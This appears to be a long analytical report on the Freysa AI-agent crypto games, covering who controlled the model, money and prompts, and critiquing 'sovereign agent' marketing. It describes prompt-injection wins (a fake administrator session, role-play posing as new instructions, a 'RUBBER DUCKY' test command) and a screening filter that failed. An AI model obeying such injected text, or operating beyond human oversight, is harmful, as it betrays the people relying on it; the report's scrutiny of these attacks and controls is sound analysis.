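Uchibeke's design assumes that the software around the model calls an outside check before every payment. Anyone who controls that software can bypass the check, and in Freysa's game that was the operators. A fixed rule on payments would have limited what players could talk the model into, but not what the operators could do.

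## What the operators could still do during the first game

During Act I, the blockchain held the money and collected the fees, while almost everything else ran on computers that the operators chose. The README gives few technical details about them, but the public facts rule out some arrangements, because anyone could read the contract's code and the five-figure prize gave people a reason to look for flaws in it.

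### Where each part of the game ran

Plisio's *Freysa AI Explained*, a 2026 guide from a crypto payments company, describes the repository as about 82% TypeScript, a language for websites and web servers, and 17% Solidity, a language for smart contracts. Plisio assigns the TypeScript to the front end, the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser. But some of the game's software must have run on a server, because it needed one key to access the language model and another to authorise the payout, and any visitor can read whatever a site sends to the browser. Willison found the winning conversation by searching the code the site sent to the browser. If the payout key had been there too, somebody would presumably have used it.

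The server also needed somewhere to store the old messages that it sent to the model with each new one, most likely a database.

An outside company probably ran the model. The README described the model as publicly available, and Starlog took this to mean a commercial service that charges per request. In early 2025 onchainlu reported that Freysa still depended on access keys that humans paid for. The operators could instead have downloaded a model and run it themselves, which would have given them more control. None of these sources names the hosting company, the database or the model provider.

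### Whether an enclave kept the operators out

If the server's software had run inside an enclave, with an attestation outsiders could check, the operators might have been unable to read the payout key or change the prompt. Several later accounts suggest that Freysa always worked this way, but none of them states that an enclave was in use in November 2024.

The reports from the week of the win do not mention an enclave. Jarrod Watts's omission is the most telling, because he was praising the game for being easy to verify. Olatunji, in *Freysa AI Surrenders $47,000 Prize after Clever User Exploits Language Loophole*, quotes him as calling everything "fully open-source and transparent". His examples were the contract's source code and the front-end repository. An enclave would have been a stronger example than either, and TEE_HEE's builders had emphasized theirs a few weeks earlier.

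The first dated use of a trusted execution environment came in December. According to the project's own description on the trading site OpenSea, Freysa created *2049 // Reflections*, a collection of 2,049 digital images, "autonomously in a trusted execution environment". The launch was probably in late December, about four weeks after Act I, because the name of the image model ends in "12.25" and some of the prompts had a Christmas theme. Even then, the image generator and two of the language models ran on outside services. According to onchainlu, buyers could check an attestation for this collection on a verification page. Neither onchainlu nor Plisio describes a similar page for Act I.

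In an article with figures up to mid-February 2025, onchainlu wrote that Freysa's enclaves were "currently deployed" on Amazon's cloud and guaranteed that even its creators could not manipulate its core operations. The article then presents the games as tests that exposed weaknesses to manipulative prompts in an otherwise effective system. "Currently" refers to February, though a reader could easily conclude that the enclaves had protected all the games.

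Plisio goes further, saying that every game paid out only after the contract had checked a zkTLS proof, which is cryptographic evidence of what a service sent over an encrypted connection. If that were true of Act I, the operators could not have released the pool without a genuine answer from the model. But Plisio also writes that every response was verified, and onchainlu reports that single requests succeeded only 80% to 90% of the time in tests of Freysa's system for verifying outside data. At those rates, between 48 and 96 of the 482 replies would have failed, and the reports from November mention no such failures. Plisio misdates the win to 30 November, although The Block had reported it early on the 29th. It also describes Act IV, which began in February 2025, as running "entirely inside TEEs", and it would be odd to single out that game if the earlier ones had done the same.

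The project's initial roadmap, which OpenSea's *FAI* reproduces, fits this order of events. The first phase made Freysa's "core capabilities" available, and the infrastructure needed for sovereignty came in the second, headed "The First Truly Sovereign Agent".

Act I therefore probably ran on an ordinary server. The operators might have used an enclave without telling anyone, but players could not have relied on a protection they didn't know about.

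### Taking the money

The contract had no way to check whether someone had persuaded Freysa, because the model ran elsewhere, so it had to act on an outside instruction. It must have restricted who could give that instruction. Otherwise anyone who read the code could have called the payout function and emptied the pool without sending a message, and nobody did so in a week. One or a few addresses could therefore release the money, and the operators' server held the private key.

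On an ordinary server, the operators could have copied the key and signed a payout themselves. A contract cannot tell whether a signature came from the model's decision or from a person, although Starlog writes that this one "appears to trust the AI's decision entirely". The contract might have blocked payouts to anyone who had not sent a message, but an operator could have got around that by paying one message fee from a new wallet. A spending limit would not have worked either, because the contract had to allow a payout of the whole pool as the prize.

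The contract may also have had functions reserved for its owner. Some contracts let the owner withdraw the balance, pause payments, or choose a new address that can authorise them. Others forward every call to a second contract that the owner can replace, so the rules can change while the address stays the same. Anyone could have looked for such functions before paying, and should still be able to, because the code of a contract on Base normally remains readable. The published accounts of the game do not list the contract's functions, and Plisio reports that no leading firm had audited the project's contracts by April 2026. The payout key was enough to take the money, with or without such functions.

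A direct withdrawal would have been obvious, because anyone can see in the public log where every payment goes. An operator could have taken the pool less conspicuously by winning the game. The operators knew which model they were using and how they had configured it, and they had the full message history, so they could have rehearsed a message in private until it worked reliably and then sent it from an anonymous wallet. At the end of the game, this would have cost $449 and brought in $47,316, including about $37,000 to $40,000 from players' fees. Outsiders would have had to trace the winner's wallet back to an operator to discover it. None of the reports suggests any connection between the operators and p0pular.eth.

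### Changing how Freysa behaved

The server sent the system prompt to the model with every message, so the operators could have edited the prompt between messages. They could have changed the model just as easily.

The Block and the repository give different versions of the prompt. The difference is probably innocent. The repository's version refers to a decision set to "True", but the game used two named tools, not a true-or-false setting, so that version may date from an earlier design. But a player preparing a message had no way to tell which version, if either, was in use.

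The repository can't settle the question now either. SourcePulse lists it as a year old and last changed ten months ago, so the operators probably kept editing it after Act I ended. Its history may show what they had published by a given date, but not what the server was running.

The operators could also have influenced the result without changing the prompt. Because a model can answer the same message differently each time, their software could have sent each message twice and paid out only if the model approved both times. A message with a 10% chance of winning would then have had a 1% chance. The operators had some incentive to prolong the game this way, because near the end each additional message added about $67 to their fund for future games. They could also have resent a message until the model approved a transfer, if they had wanted the game to end on a particular day. There is no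 evidence that they did either, and the public chat would have looked the same if they had.

Freysa's two tools only let it approve or reject a transfer. It could not set a fee, edit the website or post on X, so somebody else, or a separate program, must have written or published the post in which "Freysa" conceded defeat. TEE_HEE's builders had worked hard to prove who controlled its X account, but no description of Act I mentions a similar effort for Freysa's. When the next game began with a maximum fee of $20, down from $4,500, The Block asked Freysa why, but the model in Act I had no way to carry out such a decision.

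### Filtering what reached Freysa

Every message passed through the operators' software on its way to the model. The software could have dropped, delayed or reworded a message. It could also have left out or replaced some of the earlier messages, which might have affected the answer just as much.

Players could have caught the cruder forms of interference. Someone who paid and received no reply would have noticed, and could have proved the payment from the public log. Anyone could have compared the number of payments to the contract with the number of messages in the shared chat. Players would also have noticed changes to their own messages there. But the chat page and the model received their text separately, so the operators could have displayed the original message and sent the model a different one.

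Starlog claims that every query and decision was recorded on the blockchain. This is certainly true of the fees and the final payout, but doubtful for the rest. A refusal moves no money, so it does not require a transaction. If the full text of the messages had been on the blockchain, Willison could have copied the winning one from there. Instead, he took it from the operators' website and wrote only that he thought it was the right conversation. The contract could have stored a hash of each message when the player paid for it, which would have been cheaper than storing the full text. Players could then have proved what they had submitted, though not what the model received. Neither Starlog nor Willison mentions such a hash.

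Plisio describes the "guardian angel" as a second, smaller model that screened messages for prompt injections before they reached Freysa. Such a filter would have given the operators an official way to decide which messages got through. It was probably not part of Act I, because the winning message contained a fake administrator session, which is the kind of text the filter was supposed to stop. If the filter was in place, it failed to stop that message.

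### Shutting it down

The operators could have ended the game at any time by switching off the server or stopping payment for the model. The hosting company could also have stopped the server, and the model provider could have closed the account. All the players would have known within minutes.

If the website had disappeared at message 300, players would not have known what would happen to their money. The pool would have held about $11,300, and no rule said who should get it, because the published rules for a game without a winner applied only after 1,500 messages, when the one-hour timer would start. The published accounts also leave unclear whether the contract would have let players claim refunds, and whether the contract or the operators' server was meant to divide the pool after the timer ran out. In either case, the operators still had the payout key, so the money would not have been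 stuck. Players could not at first have told an honest failure from a theft, and would have had to watch where the pool went next.

| Power | What the operators could do | What outsiders could have detected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the money | Sign a payout, or win with a rehearsed message | The transfer and the receiving address, but not its owner | Inference from the off-chain model and the public contract; Starlog on the automatic payout |
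| Change behaviour | Edit the prompt, swap the model, or repeat a call until the answer suited them | Almost nothing, as the model had no public name | SourcePulse on the undisclosed model; the two prompts in Starlog and The Block |
| Filter messages | Drop or rewrite messages and history | A paid message with no reply, but not a different text sent to the model | Starlog on the path of a message; Willison on where he found the log |
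| Shut it down | Switch off the server or stop paying for the model | The shutdown itself, at once | Inference from the hosting; onchainlu on access keys that humans paid for |

### What the open code and public payments proved

The Base network runs the contract, and anyone can compile the published source and compare the result with the program at the contract's address. If the two match, the published rules govern the money. Outsiders can't make that comparison for a private server, even if its code is open source. The operators could publish one program and run another, and readers of the repository couldn't tell. Watts's list included the contract and the front end, which outsiders could check, but not the program between them, which called the model and held the payout key.

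The public payments show what each player paid, how the contract divided it, and that the winner received 13.19 ether. The rules and prices were also public before anyone paid, and the published prompt was at least roughly accurate.

But the payments do not show what happened between a fee and a reply. The 481 refusals are consistent with a model that received each message unaltered and answered it once, but also with software that occasionally discarded an approval.

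### Whether players needed more than this

A fair reply is that Act I was a game, and a game needs only credible rules and a payout. Players got both, since they could read the terms in advance, the pool grew in public, and the winner received all of it without having to ask the operators. Slot machine players can't inspect the software either, and few would say the casino should be unable to switch the machine off.

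The operators also had good reasons not to steal the prize pool. According to Plisio, the price of FAI, the project's token, had reached about $0.08 by early January 2025, which valued the full supply of 8.19 billion tokens at roughly $655 million. Anyone who held one ten-thousandth of the supply then had more on paper than the whole $47,000 pool. Plisio counts team or treasury addresses among the largest holders in 2026, but the operators' holdings during Act I are unknown. A team with a stake that large would have been foolish to risk a scandal by stealing the pool.

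This makes theft unlikely, but it gives players little assurance that the operators didn't influence the timing of the win. The same stake would have rewarded the operators for a long and dramatic game, and quietly interfering with the model's answers was much less likely to be discovered than theft. Casino players can also turn to a regulator, while Freysa's players apparently did not know who ran the game, since Plisio describes the team as "no longer" pseudonymous in 2026.

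Whether that was acceptable depends on what players thought they were paying for. Half of the messages cost less than $65, and many people would reasonably trust a stranger with that much for a try at a public puzzle. The 194 players who did not win had paid for the model to receive their message as they wrote it and for its first answer to count. The payout to p0pular.eth shows that the operators released the money, but they could have done that while holding all four powers, so it doesn't show whether the other players got what they paid for.

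## The later games, December 2024 to 2025

Three days after p0pular.eth won Act I, another player got Freysa to release a second prize pool. The operators then ran four more games, changing the rules each time. The last game began in February 2025.

| Game | Ended | What players had to do | Prize | How somebody won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act II | 2 December 2024 | Get Freysa to release the pool | $12,920 | Probably with text posing as new instructions |
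| Act III | December 2024 | Get Freysa to say "I love you" | $20,843 | A five-message conversation |
| Meme Engine | By mid-February 2025 | Submit the highest-scoring meme | $15,632 | A test command, according to Alea Research |
| Encyclopedia Galactica | By mid-February 2025 | Contribute essential knowledge | $6,842 | Not reported |
| Act IV | March or April 2025 | Own an influential "digital twin" | Over $200,000 | Points, with the prize shared |

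The Block gives the prizes for Acts II and III to the cent. The sums for the Meme Engine and Encyclopedia Galactica, two smaller games the project ran between the Acts, are less certain. Alea Research and onchainlu give the same figures to the dollar, but probably because both took them from the project.

### Act II: the same task at a lower price

Freysa again had to guard a pool that received 70% of every fee. The main change was that the operators cut the maximum fee from $4,500 to $20. The Block reports that they did this because the cost of Act I had scared many people off.

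The lower cap made the game a much better bet. A player paying $20 to try for $12,920 needed a one in 646 chance of winning to break even, compared with about one in 105 at the end of Act I. The price of message 482 in Act I would have bought 22 messages in Act II. According to NetEase, a Chinese news portal, 330 people had played by the time Freysa lost on 2 December, compared with 195 in the longer Act I.

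The Block says only that the winner succeeded "in a similar way" to p0pular.eth. According to Plisio, the player flooded the conversation with messages that set up a role-play, until the model treated them as an update to its system prompt. Plisio attributes this account to a thread that Jarrod Watts posted on 1 December, a day before NetEase's date for the win. Time zones could explain the gap, but Plisio also misdates the end of Act I, so its account needs some caution. If it is correct, the new cap helped the attacker, since 20 preparatory messages would have cost at most $400.

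None of these reports gives the number of messages, but the prize implies a minimum, because each message added at most $14 to the pool. Players must have sent at least about 350 messages if the operators opened the pool with the roughly $8,000 that Act I had set aside for future games, and more than 900 if the pool started empty. Act II may therefore have taken fewer messages than Act I's 482, or about twice as many.

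### Act III: a hidden prompt

In Act III, players had five messages to "evoke the feeling of love in Freysa" and get it to say "I love you". The operators put 80% of fees into the pool and capped the fee at $200. Plisio says the game ran into January 2025, but The Block reported that it finished in December 2024.

Alea Research credits the winner with patiently building a connection instead of demanding a declaration. The Block quotes the reply that ended the game as "In you, I've found what my existence has been waiting for." That sentence does not contain the required words, so either the rest of the reply did or something other than a simple text search decided that the player had won. A program can check for three words, but a person or another model has to judge whether a player has evoked a feeling.

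The operators also hid the system prompt at the start and revealed it in stages over seven days. Willison, who had praised the openness of Act I, is sceptical of contests with hidden prompts. Act III illustrates the problem, because outsiders could not tell whether the prompt they eventually read was the one that had been running all week. The operators could have published a hash of the prompt on the first day so that players could later check the revealed text against it, but none of the accounts mentions this.

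Anyone who had seen the prompt could also have played with an advantage that other players could not detect. NetEase describes the team as fewer than ten anonymous developers. The Block reports that the project did not restrict earlier winners from entering again, but does not say whether the developers could enter. There is no evidence that any developer did.

### The Meme Engine and the test command

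The Meme Engine and Encyclopedia Galactica were both under way in December. In both, players paid to submit entries instead of trying to break a rule. In the Meme Engine, they contributed to "the most improbable meme guide in the galaxy", and the entry with the "maximum memetic resonance" would win the whole pool when time ran out. The operators said they would reveal Freysa's full instructions and scoring method later. The pool was just over $5,500 when The Block wrote about it and eventually reached $15,632.

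According to Alea Research, entries were supposed to appeal to the model without being caught carrying hidden instructions. The winner submitted "RUBBER DUCKY SQUEAK SQUEAK" as a system command, and won the pool by triggering Freysa's test framework rather than by producing a particularly good meme.

A test framework is the code or instructions that developers use to check that a system works. The developers of a game like this one might want a phrase that always produces the top score, so that they could test the next step without writing a good meme each time. The phrase sounds like a developer's joke, because programmers have a tradition of finding mistakes in their code by explaining it to a rubber duck. If the operators added such a command, they should have removed it before taking players' money.

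Only Alea Research tells this story. onchainlu lists the same prize without saying how anyone won it, and Plisio reports "multiple winners", which conflicts with the rule that the best entry would win the whole prize. Alea Research links to the published conversation, which can show what the player typed and what the system answered, but not which of at least two possible parts of the system recognised the phrase.

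The operators may have left a test command in the program or in the model's hidden instructions. Or the player may have invented a test mode and the model may have accepted it, much as the model in Act I accepted an invented administrator session. In that case, the win would be another prompt injection and would reveal little about the operators. A real test command fits Alea Research's wording better, and the phrase is an odd one for a player to make up, but it is unclear how the player would have found the command. The player could have coaxed the instructions out of the model, read the command in code or instructions that the operators had published, or learned it from someone on the team.

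If the command was real, anyone who knew it could have decided the result of a game with a five-figure prize. For an operator who wanted to win anonymously, it would have been more reliable than a rehearsed message. It would also have worked if the operators had been locked out of the money, because the rules required the prize to go to the player with the highest score. Running the game in an enclave would not have prevented this, since the command would have been part of the attested code. To detect it, players would have needed to read the scoring instructions before paying, and in this game the operators had hidden them.

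The win is not evidence that the operators used the command themselves. They more likely left it in place through carelessness than by design, since an insider who wanted to win quietly would have had little reason to use a phrase that anyone could recognise as a test. The operators also appear to have honoured the result, as Alea Research includes the conversation among those that led to a payout.

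The task in Encyclopedia Galactica was to help build a "grand repository of essential knowledge", again with a scoring method the operators would reveal later. The prize pool grew from about $4,400 in December to $6,842. Plisio counts 145 participants and 880 interactions, or about six each, and again reports multiple winners. None of the accounts describes a winning entry.

### The "guardian angel"

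At some point, the operators added the "guardian angel", the smaller model that screened players' messages. Plisio says it looked for prompt injections, ready-made jailbreak texts (messages written to make a model abandon its rules) and obvious abuse. *What Is Freysa (FAI)?* also describes it as a filter on incoming messages. Alea Research says it also checked Freysa's answers against earlier ones and Freysa's actions against its core instructions.

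To stop an attack like message 482, a filter on incoming messages has to detect suspicious wording. A check on actions could instead test, regardless of wording, whether a request to pay out the whole pool is compatible with an order never to pay anyone.

None of these accounts gives a date for the guardian's introduction. Starlog found no such filter in the published code for Act I, while Alea Research described one in an article that covers the first five games but not Act IV, so the operators added it between December 2024 and early 2025. They most likely did so for Act II, because Plisio says that they strengthened Freysa's safeguards for that game, though it does not say how.

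If the guardian was running in Act II, it failed within about three days against the kind of attack it was meant to stop. It would have had less to block in Act III, where the rules invited players to win Freysa's affection. In the Meme Engine, it might have classified a phrase about a rubber duck as harmless.

Despite these failures, the guardian may have stopped many attacks that would otherwise have succeeded earlier. Judging that would require the number of messages it blocked and an estimate of how many would have worked on Freysa alone. The accounts give neither figure, and they don't specify whether players lost their fees when the guardian blocked a message.

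### Act IV: digital twins

Act IV replaced the single agent with more than 1,200. To join, each player answered a questionnaire and paid 0.1 ether to create a "digital twin", an AI agent that represented them. According to Bankless' *Freysa Act IV*, the twins began interacting on 22 February 2025 on a private server running Mastodon, open-source software for social networks. The prize pool passed $200,000 during the game.

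The twins debated one another and took part in polls, including one on whether Ethereum should split into a new version after the theft from the crypto exchange Bybit. They earned points for influencing other twins, voting, and bringing in new players. Claiming an allowance earned two points every 12 hours. In the first few days, well-known crypto personalities filled much of the top ten because of referrals, and other players complained that the game favoured them. Some of these personalities later fell in the rankings.

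Bankless describes an 18-day game, which would have ended around 12 March, the date Plisio gives. *What Is Freysa (FAI)?* says it ended in April. Bankless was writing during the game, so the operators may have extended it afterwards. The April date may instead refer to the payment of prizes. Plisio says the most successful twins shared the money.

Bankless reported that each twin's actions and wallet ran through an enclave, which made them resistant to tampering. But a twin's chance of a prize depended on points, and the operators kept changing how twins could earn them. At first, twins gained by voting with the majority in a poll. Partway through, the operators began rewarding the minority instead. They also opened virtual zones for Mumbai and New York, with separate leaderboards and prizes, and cut the entry price to 0.09 ether. A twin could have fully controlled its own wallet and still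 lost its lead because of a rule change.

The private server gave the operators another kind of control. A Mastodon server's administrator can delete posts and suspend accounts, and each twin depended on the server to see the others' posts. Nothing in Bankless's description suggests that the enclaves protected the conversation, though they might have protected the twins' private keys.

During the game, some posts resembled those of Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous person known for breaking AI safeguards. Some users on X speculated that Pliny had got into the server or had planted instructions in the news that the twins read. Bankless found no confirmation from the project and pointed out that a player's twin might have been imitating Pliny. Outsiders could not check because the server was closed.

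Players certainly influenced the twins by a simpler method, writing instructions into their twins' profiles. One such instruction was to add a long statement about how a post related to its readers' interests. Players who wrote such profiles were steering what their agents said, although Bankless describes the humans in this game as spectators.

### Comparing the games

The Block wrote in December that humans had outwitted Freysa in every game so far. That is true of Acts I and II, where it was supposed to refuse everyone, and these were the only games that directly tested whether Freysa could guard money. In Act III the operators had set out a way to win, and the Meme Engine would have paid its best entrant even if nobody had cheated. Act IV ranked the players' agents against one another.

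Several things changed between Act I and Act II, so the two games are not a controlled comparison. The operators cut the fee cap, apparently strengthened the safeguards, and may have changed the model. Players could also now study a message that had worked. If Act II had lasted much longer, it would have been unclear whether the new safeguards were responsible or whether cheap messages had attracted less careful attempts.

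Even identical games would have given little information about the chance of winning per message, because each one stopped at the first success. If every message in Act I had the same independent chance of winning, a win on message 482 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance anywhere from about one in 19,000 to one in 130. If two games had the same chance per message, one would still take at least twice as many messages as the other about two-thirds of the time.

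A public contest that ran in March and April 2025 avoided much of this problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored it with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the organisers' 44 scenarios, each with a defined agent, simulated tools, a harmful goal for the attacker and detailed criteria for success. Players attacked anonymised agents either by chatting with them or by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as log entries. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the total number of successful attacks as well as speed and being first, so players had a reason to continue after someone had beaten a scenario. This let the organisers count repeated successes on the same task, whereas Freysa's operators got one success per game and then changed the task.

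Freysa's operators had all 482 messages from Act I, with the model's answers, and could have cheaply tested the guardian by sending the same messages to the new setup with the guardian switched on and then off. This would have shown whether the guardian caught message 482, though not how Act II would go. Neither The Block nor the later guides to the project mention such a test.

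## How Freysa was marketed as beyond its creators' control

Players twice persuaded Freysa to give up its prize money within ten days of its launch. Yet descriptions of it grew bolder over the following months, changing from a game about breaking an AI to an agent that acted without human control. Some of the boldest phrases came from newsletters and token listings, while the claims in the project's own documents were often weaker.

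### From "adversarial agent game" to "sovereign agent"

The project first promoted Freysa as "the world's first adversarial agent game". Willison attributes the phrase to the project, and The Block repeated it on 29 November 2024. The phrase doesn't describe who controls the agent. According to SourcePulse, the operators designed the game to test AI safety and human control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The Block made the agent sound more independent by writing that "Freysa imposed growing fees", although the operators had fixed the fee formula before the game opened.

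In December, The Block interviewed Freysa by email, with its developers facilitating the exchange. The answers were in the first person and presented the operators' choices as Freysa's wishes. The operators had lowered the maximum fee in Act II, which Freysa explained by saying, "I wish to meet as many humans as possible in this grand dance". They had hidden the system prompt in Act III, and Freysa said it had discovered the importance of keeping its directive private. When The Block asked what the developer intended to do with the fees, Freysa did not mention the developer and referred to "future ambitions I might develop".

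These answers are poor evidence that Freysa had plans of its own. Freysa said in one that its "sole purpose" was evolving through interaction, and in another that its "only goal" was meeting many humans. A language model will produce motives for any character it plays, and the developers could have edited the replies or written them. Even so, Freysa never claimed in these answers that the developers had lost control. It used the word "sovereign" once, to describe money, when it said that blockchains were its "only path to sovereign currency" because it had no human identity documents.

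Later that month, the project linked Freysa's independence to hardware by selling images that it said Freysa had created autonomously in an enclave. By mid-February 2025, two newsletters had extended this claim from the images to the whole agent. Alea Research wrote that enclaves proved Freysa's decisions were "truly its own, not manipulated behind the scenes". onchainlu was the most explicit, writing that even the system's creators could not manipulate its core operations.

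Token listings then shortened the claim. Trezor's *Safe & secure Freysa AI wallet*, from a company that makes devices for storing private keys, calls Freysa "the world's first sovereign agent" and says that its keys let it act "autonomously without human control". The page is undated, but the products it lists suggest it is from 2025. In 2026, a guide on Coinranking, a site that tracks token prices, defined a sovereign agent as one that operates "without human oversight or intermediaries", and a description on DEX Screener, a similar site, said "The sovereignty is absolute."

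Trezor's text refers to "the mission of the team" and reads like copy that the project supplied, as token projects often do. The DEX Screener text is the most extreme version, but its author is unknown, so the operators may not have written it.

The claim that Freysa was first is doubtful. Trezor's text defines Freysa's sovereignty by its possession of keys, but TEE_HEE, which a team from Nous Research and Teleport released in October 2024, already held its own keys. Freysa's first game probably ran without an enclave.

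### Four claims in one word

"Sovereign" could mean that only Freysa held its keys, that its creators could not change its decisions, that it funded itself, or that nobody could stop it. The project clearly made the first claim, but the evidence that it made the others is weaker.

The project's most precise statement of this claim is in Freysa's *nitriding-agent*, a public code repository for an agent that runs in an Amazon enclave. The program generates a random key pair when it starts, and "No one but the agent" has access to the private key. *Building Frontier Systems for Forecasting*, the home page of Eternis, the company behind Freysa, similarly describes "An agent with her own money and private keys". An enclave can support such a claim, and outsiders can check part of it through attestation.

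Trezor's text presents an agent that holds keys as acting without human control, but the second does not follow from the first. Trezor sells its devices on the principle that whoever holds the keys controls the coins. That works for people because they decide for themselves when to sign, but an agent's code and language model determine when it signs, and other people may be able to change both.

onchainlu seems to have relied on the project's documentation, so the claim that Freysa's makers could not alter its decisions may have come from the operators. But the same article describes a committee whose members could approve changes to Freysa's code at set intervals. According to the article, the agent had exclusive control between updates, and people supervised it during them. onchainlu called this a balance between "necessary oversight and autonomous operation", but the phrase "without human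 control" leaves out the oversight.

The project also used "sovereign" for a way of hosting software. It described its command-line package for other developers as a "CLI tool to make your agent sovereign". According to Freysa's instructions, a developer packages the agent's code with a template and then prepares it for an enclave. The developer still writes that code and chooses the agent's instructions.

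The project planned for Freysa to support itself financially but had no working system for this. onchainlu reported that Freysa depended on model access that people paid for, and called this "a limitation that contradicts its core goal of autonomy". The project proposed that Freysa would later earn money by performing smart-contract operations, using financial services on the blockchain and sharing revenue, but onchainlu found these plans largely undefined. Asked about this in the December interview, Freysa answered that it was "still learning what it means to exist as an economic entity".

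Alea Research nonetheless wrote that Freysa had autonomously managed "hundreds of thousands in funds". The five prizes that the newsletter lists add up to about $103,000, which Freysa held for the eventual winners. Alea Research may also have counted the image sale. Selling all 2,049 images at 0.25 ether each would have brought in about 512 ether, or about $1.7 million at $3,350 per ether, but the real total was lower because the project gave some images to early players. Alea Research does not say whether Freysa or the operators received the money.

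The idea that nobody can stop Freysa appears mainly on DEX Screener, which calls it "permanent" and "truly unchained". Eternis' home page doesn't make this claim. The closest statement in the longer token description on OpenSea is that the design "promotes resilience" against dependence on cloud providers, although Freysa's enclaves were running on Amazon's cloud in February 2025.

### The roadmap

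The project's roadmap was more cautious than the word "sovereign" implied. It had three phases:

1. "Freysa's Foundations" would release the core capabilities and demonstrate "the potential of sovereign AI agents".
2. "The First Truly Sovereign Agent" would add the infrastructure needed for sovereignty and autonomous operation.
3. "Democratizing Sovereign Agents" would give other developers infrastructure that was ready for production use.

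Under this plan, Freysa was not yet truly sovereign in the first phase. Anyone who read the phases in order would have learned that the locks came later.

But the roadmap's introduction describes a journey "from the first truly sovereign AI agent" to a platform for others, as if Freysa had already completed the second phase. OpenSea places the roadmap under a paragraph that calls Freysa the world's first "evolving Sovereign AI Agent". The phases have no dates, so a token buyer could not tell from the roadmap which one the project had reached.

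The Coinranking guide is similarly inconsistent. It says that Freysa's agents can sign transactions without any human in the loop, but buyers who read as far as its list of risks would also find "Centralization risk in early infrastructure choices before full decentralization".

### Eternis and Srikar Varadaraj

Eternis is an AI company in San Francisco. Agent Community, a directory of AI agent companies, says Eternis was founded in 2024 and calls Freysa perhaps its most notable experiment. In February 2025, onchainlu named Srikar Varadaraj, the founder of Eternis, as Freysa's creator. Eternis lists Freysa among its products on its home page, which puts the connection beyond reasonable doubt. Coinranking was therefore out of date when it wrote in 2026 that the team "has not been publicly named".

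PANews' *Eternis AI, the team behind Freysa AI, has raised $30 million*, a summary of a May 2025 report by The Block, names four co-founders: Varadaraj; Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari, who had worked at the blockchain project Celo; Ken Li, a former investment director at Binance Labs; and Augustinas Malinauskas, former chief technology officer of the company Views. According to *Srikar Varadaraj*, a biography from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, Varadaraj had co-founded the credit-scoring project Spectral and had been a doctoral candidate in computer science at New York University.

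The biography uses "sovereign" in almost the opposite sense from the marketing, because the person is sovereign and owns the AI. It says that Eternis works on running AI models in enclaves "for sovereign ownership of personal AI", and on keys that people delegate to agents. Chartable's *Srikar Varadaraj, founder and CEO of Eternis, on redefining digital identity*, a podcast listing from around the end of 2024, describes a similar aim. Varadaraj wanted every human to have an AI agent that could perform arbitrary tasks while protecting "personal agency". An enclave can support an agent that answers to its owner, by keeping a cloud company away from a user's AI, or one that answers to nobody, by keeping developers away from the agent's wallet.

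Freysa also gained a well-known supporter in Eric Conner, who co-wrote EIP-1559, a major change to how Ethereum charges transaction fees. Mishra (2025), in *Ethereum Core Developer Eric Conner Departs as Vitalik Dismisses Calls for Leadership*, reported that Conner was leaving the Ethereum community after nearly 11 years to join Freysa. He left after Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, rejected a change of leadership and said that he was in charge until a board could be set up. Freysa's promise not to depend on any one person's control had an obvious appeal in that dispute.

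Investment in the project was much larger than the fees from the games. In May 2025, the team told its Telegram group that it had received more than $30 million in funding. Coinbase Ventures confirmed to The Block that it had invested in Eternis as part of a $30 million round. Selini Capital, a crypto trading firm, confirmed only that it had bought into a round of Freysa's token, FAI, and declined to comment on the total. MergerLinks' *The investors completed the $30m funding round in Eternis AI* (2025) names DVC and North Island Ventures as the other investors.

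The investors may have cared little about whether Freysa was sovereign. Eternis was also developing personal digital twins, and in 2026 its home page gave more prominence to forecasting than to Freysa. Still, Freysa had made the company visible. According to Alea Research, by early 2025 Freysa had attracted the attention of Brian Armstrong, who runs Coinbase, and Jordi Alexander, the founder of Selini Capital. Coinbase also had an interest in the project's success because it had developed Base, the network Freysa used.

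### The FAI token and the grants fund

The FAI token launched on Base on the same day as the game. According to onchainlu, all of the roughly 8.19 billion tokens went into a trading pool on Aerodrome, an exchange that runs on smart contracts, together with 30.1 wETH, a token worth the same as ether. Whoever supplies such a pool normally receives tokens that let them withdraw its contents. The project destroyed these, so nobody could withdraw the pool's ether and leave FAI's buyers unable to sell. Anyone could check on the blockchain that the project had given up this power, though it applied to the token's market and not to the agent.

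Coinranking describes the launch as fair, with no insider allocation, because everyone had to buy from the pool. Early buyers nevertheless got extraordinarily good terms. If the pool used the standard formula, which keeps the product of the two balances constant, buying a fraction *f* of all the tokens at the start cost

30.1 × *f* / (1 − *f*) ether, before trading fees.

One percent of the supply would have cost about 0.3 ether (roughly $1,000), and ten percent 3.3 ether (about $11,200). FAI peaked at around $0.075 and had fallen to $0.027 by mid-February 2025, when onchainlu valued the whole supply at about $221 million. At that price, one percent was worth $2.2 million and ten percent $22 million, although selling so much at once would have driven the price down.

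The rules were the same for every buyer, but the people who launched the token knew when trading would open. It is unknown whether any of them bought early. Selini's purchase in a later token round shows that somebody had a large amount of FAI to sell. If the whole supply began in the pool, the seller must have bought the tokens or received them from someone who had. Because of that round, Coinranking's statement that there was "no private sale" can be true of the launch at most. Coinranking counts only 7.65 billion tokens as circulating and does not explain who holds the remaining 540 million or so.

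FAI had few defined uses when it was valued at $221 million. OpenSea says that holders could use it to take part in Freysa's challenges and perhaps, later, for governance. onchainlu found little detail in the project's documentation about the token's role and thought the project's economics were less developed than its technology. The price therefore depended mostly on what buyers expected Freysa to become. A token linked to the first independent AI would be easier to sell than one linked to a puzzle with a five-figure prize, so holders had a reason to repeat the word "sovereign" whether or not the operators encouraged them. onchainlu counted 96,794 holders in mid-February.

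Alea Research reported that community members had donated $10 million in FAI to Freysa's grants fund, including $500,000 from Justin Bram. The donations were worth nearly a hundred times the five prizes combined, but their value depended on the token's price. If the donors gave at the peak, the fund would have received about 133 million tokens, worth $3.6 million by mid-February. Large holders might also benefit from their gifts, since money for development could raise the value of the tokens they kept.

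Neither newsletter says who could spend the money in "Freysa's grants fund," and the name could apply whether a few people or Freysa held its keys. If people held them, they controlled most of the money given in Freysa's name. If Freysa did, whoever could update its code might have been able to redirect grants worth millions of dollars.

By January 2026, OpenSea listed a price of $0.0026 and a total value of $21.6 million, about a tenth of the February 2025 figure.

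### The builders' case

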